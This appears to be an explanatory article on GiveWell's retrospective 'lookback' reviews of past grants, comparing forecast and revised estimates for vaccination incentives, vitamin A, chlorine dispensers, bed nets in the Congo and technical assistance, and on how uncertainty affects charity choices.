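A large difference in certainty between two options can change which one a donor should choose. A donor comparing nets with a campaign for policy reform should want the campaign's estimate to be several times higher, unless there is good reason to think that campaigns vary enormously in how much good they do. Giving only to the Top Charities is a crude way to apply this rule and will sometimes exclude a better programme, but titotal approves of it because the Top Charities' programmes have so much trial evidence.

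GiveWell mostly compares programmes with its funding bar instead of with one another, but the same problem arises. If the prior is 5 and the true spread is 5, as before, a well-studied programme with an error spread of 5 needs an unadjusted estimate of 7 to reach a best guess of 6, the current bar. A programme with an error spread of 15 needs an estimate of 15. If GiveWell applied the same bar to unadjusted estimates, it would approve many uncertain programmes that don't deserve funding. Its discounts are supposed to prevent this, and mistakes in them matter most for grants just above the bar.

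A donor choosing between GiveWell's grants and GiveDirectly's cash transfers has more room for error. If GiveWell overestimated its average 2025 grant by 25%, as in titotal's first simulation, that grant was worth about 13 times the benchmark instead of 16. This is still more than three times GiveWell's estimate for GiveDirectly, which is 3 to 4 times the benchmark. A grant that only just met GiveWell's funding bar would fall from 6 times the benchmark to 4.8, not far above the estimate for GiveDirectly.

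## What happened when GiveWell checked its forecasts

In 2025, GiveWell began systematically checking how grants turned out after charities had spent them, in reviews it calls *lookbacks*. Such checks are necessary because GiveWell couldn't tell from its spreadsheets if its forecasts were, for example, 25% too high on average.

GiveWell usually does a lookback two to three years after making a grant. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* explains that its researchers review the programme's data, talk to the charity and to outsiders who know its work, and update their own research. They then build a new cost-effectiveness model and compare it with the original. For most grants, a lookback therefore produces a second estimate, not a count of lives saved.

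The costs per death averted in the table are simply spending divided by deaths averted.

| Grant | Forecast | Revised estimate | Cost per death averted, before and after | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, vaccination in Nigeria ($17 million) | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | $4,000, then $2,200 | Cost per child halved |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria ($5.5 million spent) | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | $2,500, then $12,200 | Less deficiency, and more children already covered |
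| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi (about $65 million) | 9,000 deaths averted | 7,600, before later surveys lowered it further | $7,200, then $8,500 | Fewer people used them |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo ($17.5 million) | Above the funding bar | About the same, perhaps slightly better | Not available | Several changes roughly cancelled out |
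| Results for Development, pneumonia treatment in Tanzania ($13 million) | Above the funding bar | About the same | Not available | Unclear what the government would have done alone |
| Evidence Action, deworming in India (about $10 million) | None made | 8 times the benchmark | Not applicable | No forecast to compare |
| Fortify Health, fortified flour in India (2021 grant) | Likely to meet the bar if it grew | About twice as cost-effective as forecast | Not applicable | Faster growth and lower spending |

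### One estimate doubled, another fell by four fifths

GiveWell expected New Incentives to spend about $40 for each child it enrolled, but the charity spent about $20. At half the cost, the same money can enroll twice as many children, which by itself would raise the forecast from 4,300 deaths averted to 8,600, close to the revised figure of 7,900. The estimate rose because the program cost less per child than expected, not because of new evidence that the payments save lives.

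GiveWell credits economies of scale, the charity's own savings and a fall in the value of the Nigerian naira, but hasn't worked out how much each contributed. The fall in the naira was luck and could reverse. Inflation made the payments worth less. In the July 2025 version of the lookback, GiveWell put their real value at 77% of what families received during the original trial. A smaller incentive may persuade fewer parents, but GiveWell took its estimate of the programme's effect on vaccination from that trial, which ended in 2020. The charity had begun surveying vaccination rates in its newer areas, but GiveWell hadn't fully reviewed the results.

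GiveWell had also made 21 narrower predictions about the programme, of which 8 proved accurate. Quality held up better during the expansion than GiveWell expected, but vaccine shortages were worse. GiveWell did not explicitly predict how many children the charity would enrol. It estimated that fraudulent repeat enrolments, in which a caregiver signs up the same child twice, rose from 5% of the total in 2020 to about 11% in 2023.

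Helen Keller Intl handed out about 11 million vitamin A supplements in five Nigerian states over two years, roughly what GiveWell had expected. But GiveWell overestimated what the supplements would achieve. It says it had assumed that 25% of Nigerian children lacked vitamin A, while a newer national survey suggested 14%. It had also guessed that only 5% of children would get supplements without the charity, and now thinks about 45% would.

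Updating the data on deficiency and disease cut the programme's estimated value by about 60%, and updating the estimate of existing coverage cut it by about 40%. Together, the two updates leave 24% of the original estimate (0.4 × 0.6), which explains most of the fall from 2,200 deaths to 450. The 5% was a rough guess that GiveWell had used everywhere the charity worked, so its estimates for other countries may have contained the same error.

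The lower figure is uncertain too. The survey measured deficiency in two ways that gave very different results, and GiveWell doesn't fully understand why. GiveWell has since also revised its interpretation of the vitamin A trials.

Acting on such estimates also causes problems. In 2021, GiveWell did not forecast results for each state separately. When it later did, Akwa Ibom and Ekiti fell below its bar, and Helen Keller Intl left both soon after arriving. The state governments were unhappy, and the charity told GiveWell that coverage fell immediately. GiveWell now worries that noisy figures for individual states could mislead it about where to work. It plans to check them against the views of health ministries and the charity before leaving a place that falls just below the bar.

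Fortify Health, which helps Indian mills add iron and vitamins to wheat flour, did better than GiveWell had forecast. GiveWell reports that the charity increased its output 30-fold, reached more people than projected and spent well under its budget. GiveWell estimates that the 2021 grant was roughly twice as cost-effective as expected, and has renewed its support with $10 million.

### An error in the check itself

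GiveWell published its first two lookbacks on 9 July 2025. Twelve days later, it found a mistake in the New Incentives calculation. GiveWell had originally estimated that $120 million of grants averted about 27,000 deaths, and it corrected this to about 45,000. It also admitted that the $120 million was misleading to highlight, because it included money New Incentives hadn't spent, for infants it hadn't enrolled. The corrected lookback covers only the first $17 million.

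Correcting an arithmetic error in the review multiplied the estimate by about 1.7. GiveWell's forecast and its revised estimate for the $17 million grant differ by a factor of about 1.8, so the arithmetic error was nearly as large as the forecasting error the review was meant to measure.

One outsider did a rough check and thought the original figure was too high. GiveWell replied that the difference came mainly from the number of children its money had enrolled, and that with GiveWell's number, the outsider's method gave an upper limit of roughly 60,000 deaths averted. Both the original figure and the corrected 45,000 fall below that limit, so it can't distinguish between them.

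### How a charity's monitoring missed most of its shortfall

In January 2022 GiveWell recommended up to $64.7 million for Evidence Action to install and maintain chlorine dispensers beside village water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. People turn a valve to put chlorine into their container before they fill it. By the end of 2023 the charity was running about 53,000 dispensers, slightly more than planned, and had spent 8% less than projected. It measured a chlorination rate of 56%, one percentage point above GiveWell's forecast.

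A separate study of water treatment in Kenya, which covered some of the same villages, gave the first sign of a problem. It found much less chlorine in use than Evidence Action's monitoring had. The comparison was imperfect because researchers had used different methods and collected much of the data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Evidence Action therefore ran a new check in 69 Kenyan villages. Its staff repeated their usual monitoring while independent surveyors tried to visit every household. The charity concluded that about 40% fewer people in Kenya were using the dispensers than it had believed.

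GiveWell published its lookback in September 2025, before anyone knew whether Uganda and Malawi had the same problem. It assumed a 25% shortfall there and lowered its estimate of the whole grant's cost-effectiveness from 7 times its benchmark to 5 times. GiveWell reports that independent surveys in those two countries later found only about a third as many people using the dispensers as it had previously estimated.

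If deaths averted fell in proportion to use, the grant would have averted about 3,000 deaths instead of 9,000, at roughly $21,600 per death averted. These figures come from simple scaling, not from GiveWell, and may understate the deaths averted in Kenya, where the earlier check found a smaller gap.

Staff apparently hadn't followed the written monitoring instructions. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a webinar transcript, Julie Faller, a programme director at GiveWell, describes problems in which households staff visited and how they read the chlorine tests. She says three or four such biases multiplied together. Three errors that each inflated the count by 45% would be enough to triple it.

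GiveWell decided not to renew the programme in Uganda and Malawi. Evidence Action announced in *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard* that it would, over 24 months, leave Malawi and shrink its Ugandan work to 55% of its reach. It had already decided to close more than half of its Kenyan programme. Both organisations deserve credit for publishing such a damaging result.

This case should worry donors more than the others. The grant was on budget and on target, and the charity's data matched the forecast. Without an unrelated study in some of the same villages, GiveWell might well have recorded it as a success. The two grants for the independent surveys totaled about $926,000, according to GiveWell, or 1.4% of the grant for the dispensers. GiveWell could afford a similar check on most of its large grants.

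GiveWell has doubts about Helen Keller Intl's coverage surveys in Nigeria, because the people handing out supplements apparently knew in advance which rounds surveyors would check. The charity has agreed to changes, including having independent monitors visit a tenth of the surveyed areas.

### Did nets in the Congo reduce deaths?

For the Against Malaria Foundation's 2023 grant, GiveWell tried to measure deaths instead of only updating its model. The Democratic Republic of the Congo holds its net campaigns at different times in different provinces, so children born in the same month may start life with new nets at home or with worn-out ones, depending on where they live. In 2023 and 2024, a national survey asked women about their children's births and deaths. GiveWell's researchers linked the answers to the campaign dates and compared children born just after a campaign with children born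 just before it.

Because child deaths may have been falling anyway, GiveWell's analysis, which follows a 2019 study by Dolan and colleagues, compares changes in death rates across provinces with and without a recent net campaign. Suppose the death rate falls from 9% to 7.5% between children born before and after a campaign in one province, and from 9% to 8.6% over the same months in a province with no campaign. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, or 1.1 percentage points. The analysis allows each province its own trend. GiveWell also describes comparing households fairly near each other on opposite sides of a provincial border, where one side had recently received nets.

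GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*, a summary of the June 2026 webinar, reported that the campaigns had cut the risk of child death by about 25%. By August, GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* gave a lower and less certain figure. In rural areas where conditions especially favour malaria, children born in the year after a campaign had a death rate 1.3 percentage points lower, a fall of 16%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3, so this result alone doesn't rule out no effect. When GiveWell tested all the groups born after a campaign together, the result was statistically significant (p = 0.021).

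The lower figure agrees better with GiveWell's model. The model predicts that nets cut malaria deaths by 28% in the first year. Malaria accounts for at most about half of all child deaths in these areas, so total child deaths should fall by no more than 14%. A 25% fall would have been nearly double the prediction, although in June GiveWell had called that figure very close to what it expected.

The result could be biased because nobody assigned the campaign dates at random. If a province gets its nets when money arrives or fighting dies down, its clinics may improve at the same time, and the estimated effect of the nets would include the effect of better clinics. Mothers may also misremember when a child was born or died. The study would miss some of the nets' benefit because children born shortly before a campaign soon get nets too, so it compares them with children protected slightly earlier,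 rather than comparing children who have nets with children who never get them. The country also has only 26 provinces, which gives researchers few separate campaign dates to study.

The researchers also had some choice of analyses, although following a published method limited it. In a conversation that GiveWell first recorded for its staff, the researcher Steven Brownstone says he initially gave up on the mortality analysis, then tried it again after using the same survey to study how net use changes over time after a campaign. GiveWell used an AI coding tool for some of the work, with staff checking the results, and hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. In August, GiveWell was still reviewing the replication, three months after approving the $276 million grant that the study had helped to justify.

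The study is still better evidence than rerunning the spreadsheet, because it uses data on recent deaths in the country where GiveWell is spending the money. It gives moderate support to the claim that nets still save lives there, but doesn't show precisely how many.

### What people said about the nets

GiveWell also paid Marakuja, a Congolese research organisation, to interview people in five provinces, from health administrators to groups of mothers in villages. The interviewers focused on places where campaigns had run into trouble. They heard about people making nets into rafts, fraud, and distributors who gave extra nets to people they knew. They also heard about workers who took a boat to villages they couldn't reach by motorbike.

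GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, found this reassuring, because the model already assumes that many nets will go missing or unused, and the problems seemed to be about that large. He says he would be less likely to trust a report of no problems. But interviews in places chosen for their difficulties can't show how common fraud is across the country, and are more useful for finding kinds of failure that a survey wouldn't ask about. GiveWell can learn more about the size of the losses from household surveys of who has a net and sleeps under it, so it compared the foundation's data with the national survey and with a survey of its own.

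GiveWell concluded in its lookback that the grant did about as much good as expected, although parts of the model changed a lot. Brownstone says GiveWell had historically assumed that campaigns would still happen without its money, but later. It has since learned that Congolese nets wear out faster than it thought, so a delayed campaign leaves children with little protection while they wait. Partly because of this, the 2026 grant will pay for campaigns every 24 months instead of every 30 in up to five provinces with especially high malaria mortality.

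### The record on advice to governments

Technical assistance grants are harder to judge, even years later. Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell directed $13 million to Results for Development, which helped Tanzania's government supply clinics with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The share of health facilities stocking it rose from about 48% to 90%, and the government took over buying and paying for it. But the government had asked for help because it already wanted to increase the supply, so the supply might have risen without the grant.

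GiveWell looked at medicines the programme didn't target, such as paracetamol and zinc, to estimate what would have happened without it. Their supply also rose, but more slowly. If it rose by 20 percentage points, for example, subtracting that from amoxicillin's 42-point rise would credit the programme with 22 points. But a ministry that had already made amoxicillin a priority might have raised its supply by 35 points without the advisers, who would then have added only 7.

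Adam Salisbury, who led the review, found better evidence by asking what the advisers did. Tanzanian officials told him that the government had bought too little because its old forecasting method underestimated demand, and that the advisers rebuilt the method. The government later got help with forecasts for bed nets and HIV drugs too, a benefit GiveWell hadn't predicted. This evidence makes it quite believable that the advisers had some effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

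The deworming grants in India have the same problem and worse data. GiveWell found that government figures for the share of children treated rose from about 55% to 80% within three years of Evidence Action's arrival. If Evidence Action's advisers caused the whole rise, their work was worth about 25 times the benchmark. GiveWell's best guess is 8 times, with a middle range of 2 to 16. Surveys supported by Evidence Action showed large falls in worm infections, but a government survey showed much smaller ones, and GiveWell couldn't explain the difference. GiveWell hadn't paid for a survey before the work began. Evidence Action employees were present when GiveWell's staff later interviewed Indian officials.

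GiveWell again found conflicting figures when it reviewed about $14 million for iron and folic acid supplements in India, and decided it should have set clearer milestones at the start. A presidential election delayed another grant, for introducing the malaria vaccine in Kenya. Salisbury says GiveWell should have anticipated the election, unlike the pandemic that delayed the work in Tanzania.

Since 2019 GiveWell has recommended about $120 million for technical assistance across nine programmes. It has reviewed five of them, which together received about $45 million. GiveWell says it would make those grants again but is highly uncertain what would have happened without them. Its verdict is weak evidence of success, because the record would look much the same if officials had welcomed the free help and health services had been improving anyway.

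*Technical Support Units*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that this doesn't fit GiveWell's evidence-based approach. It cites a 2001 review that found little evidence on whether technical assistance works, and objects to GiveWell spending $6 million on such advisers. GiveWell answered that packages of advice differ so much that it might not have learned much about these grants even from a favourable review, and that high uncertainty doesn't rule out a grant from its All Grants Fund.

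That is a fair defence of taking the risk, but GiveWell still has to learn from the results. Salisbury now spends less time on detailed models of such grants and more on asking officials what obstacles they face. This may well lead to better grants, but it will also make them harder to check unless GiveWell writes down beforehand what it expects to change and by when.

### Earlier reversals

GiveWell had changed its mind about recommendations long before 2025. VillageReach, which worked on getting vaccines to rural clinics in Mozambique, was once its top-rated charity. GiveWell later re-examined the pilot project behind that rating and became much less sure that VillageReach had caused the rise in vaccination, because it found other plausible explanations. The same question about cause came up again in Tanzania and India more than a decade later.

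No Lean Season, an Evidence Action programme in Bangladesh, offered poor rural workers small loans to travel for work in the hungry months before the harvest. Early trials were promising, and GiveWell made it a Top Charity in 2017. A larger trial of the expanded programme found no clear effect on migration or income. The programme came off the list in 2018, and Evidence Action closed it in 2019.

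That trial was a stronger test than almost any lookback, because researchers compared people who were offered the loans with similar people who weren't. A review of spending and loan numbers could have found the programme running smoothly. GiveWell is looking into whether it could run large trials of how water chlorination and vitamin A affect child deaths.

### Large misses and narrow decisions

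GiveWell's estimate for New Incentives was too low by a factor of about two. Its estimate for the vitamin A grant was nearly five times too high, and its estimate of how many people used the dispensers was about three times too high. Grant decisions often depend on much smaller differences. Alex Cohen, who manages the lookback team, says it's easy to reject a programme at 8 times the benchmark when the bar is 10, and to forget how uncertain the 8 is. He remembers that New Incentives was close to the bar when GiveWell first considered it. If GiveWell had been slightly more pessimistic, it could have rejected the programme, and thousands more people could have died.

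A typical grant has more room for error. The 2025 average was 16 times the benchmark. A grant at that level that missed its forecast as badly as the dispensers did would end up at about 5 times the benchmark, just below the current bar of 6. If it missed as badly as the vitamin A grant, it would end up at about 3 times, roughly level with GiveDirectly's cash transfers.

Errors also partly cancel across a portfolio. GiveWell forecast that its grants for New Incentives, vitamin A and dispensers would together avert 15,500 deaths for $87 million, or about $5,600 each. With the rough figure of 3,000 for the dispensers, the revised total is about 11,350 deaths averted, 27% fewer than forecast, at about $7,700 each. The dispensers account for three quarters of the money, so the shortfall reflects one very large mistake more than GiveWell's usual accuracy.

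GiveWell chose its first grants for review because they were large or important, enough time had passed, and the findings could inform upcoming decisions, so the 27% figure can't be taken as its average error. Reviewing a random sample would give a better idea of its record and help show whether GiveWell tends to overestimate the programmes it selects. The results so far are too few and too mixed to tell whether it does.

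Most of the revised estimates also keep assumptions that the forecasts relied on. The dispenser lookback still took the effect of clean water on child deaths from older trials, which found a larger benefit than the reduction in diarrhoea alone would explain. GiveWell's best guess was a 6% fall in deaths, with a middle range of 3% to 10%. If that figure is wrong, both the forecast and the lookback are wrong, even if the count of users is accurate.

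Hassenfeld says that, as far as he knows, systematic comparisons of this kind are extremely rare among grantmakers. Reviews of finished projects are more common. The World Bank's staff write a completion report on each project, and a separate evaluation group reviews it. These reviewers mainly assess whether a project met its objectives, whereas GiveWell also checks whether it was right about how much good the money would do. The vitamin A grant shows why the second check matters. Helen Keller Intl delivered the supplements on target, but GiveWell thinks they averted only a fifth of the deaths it had forecast.
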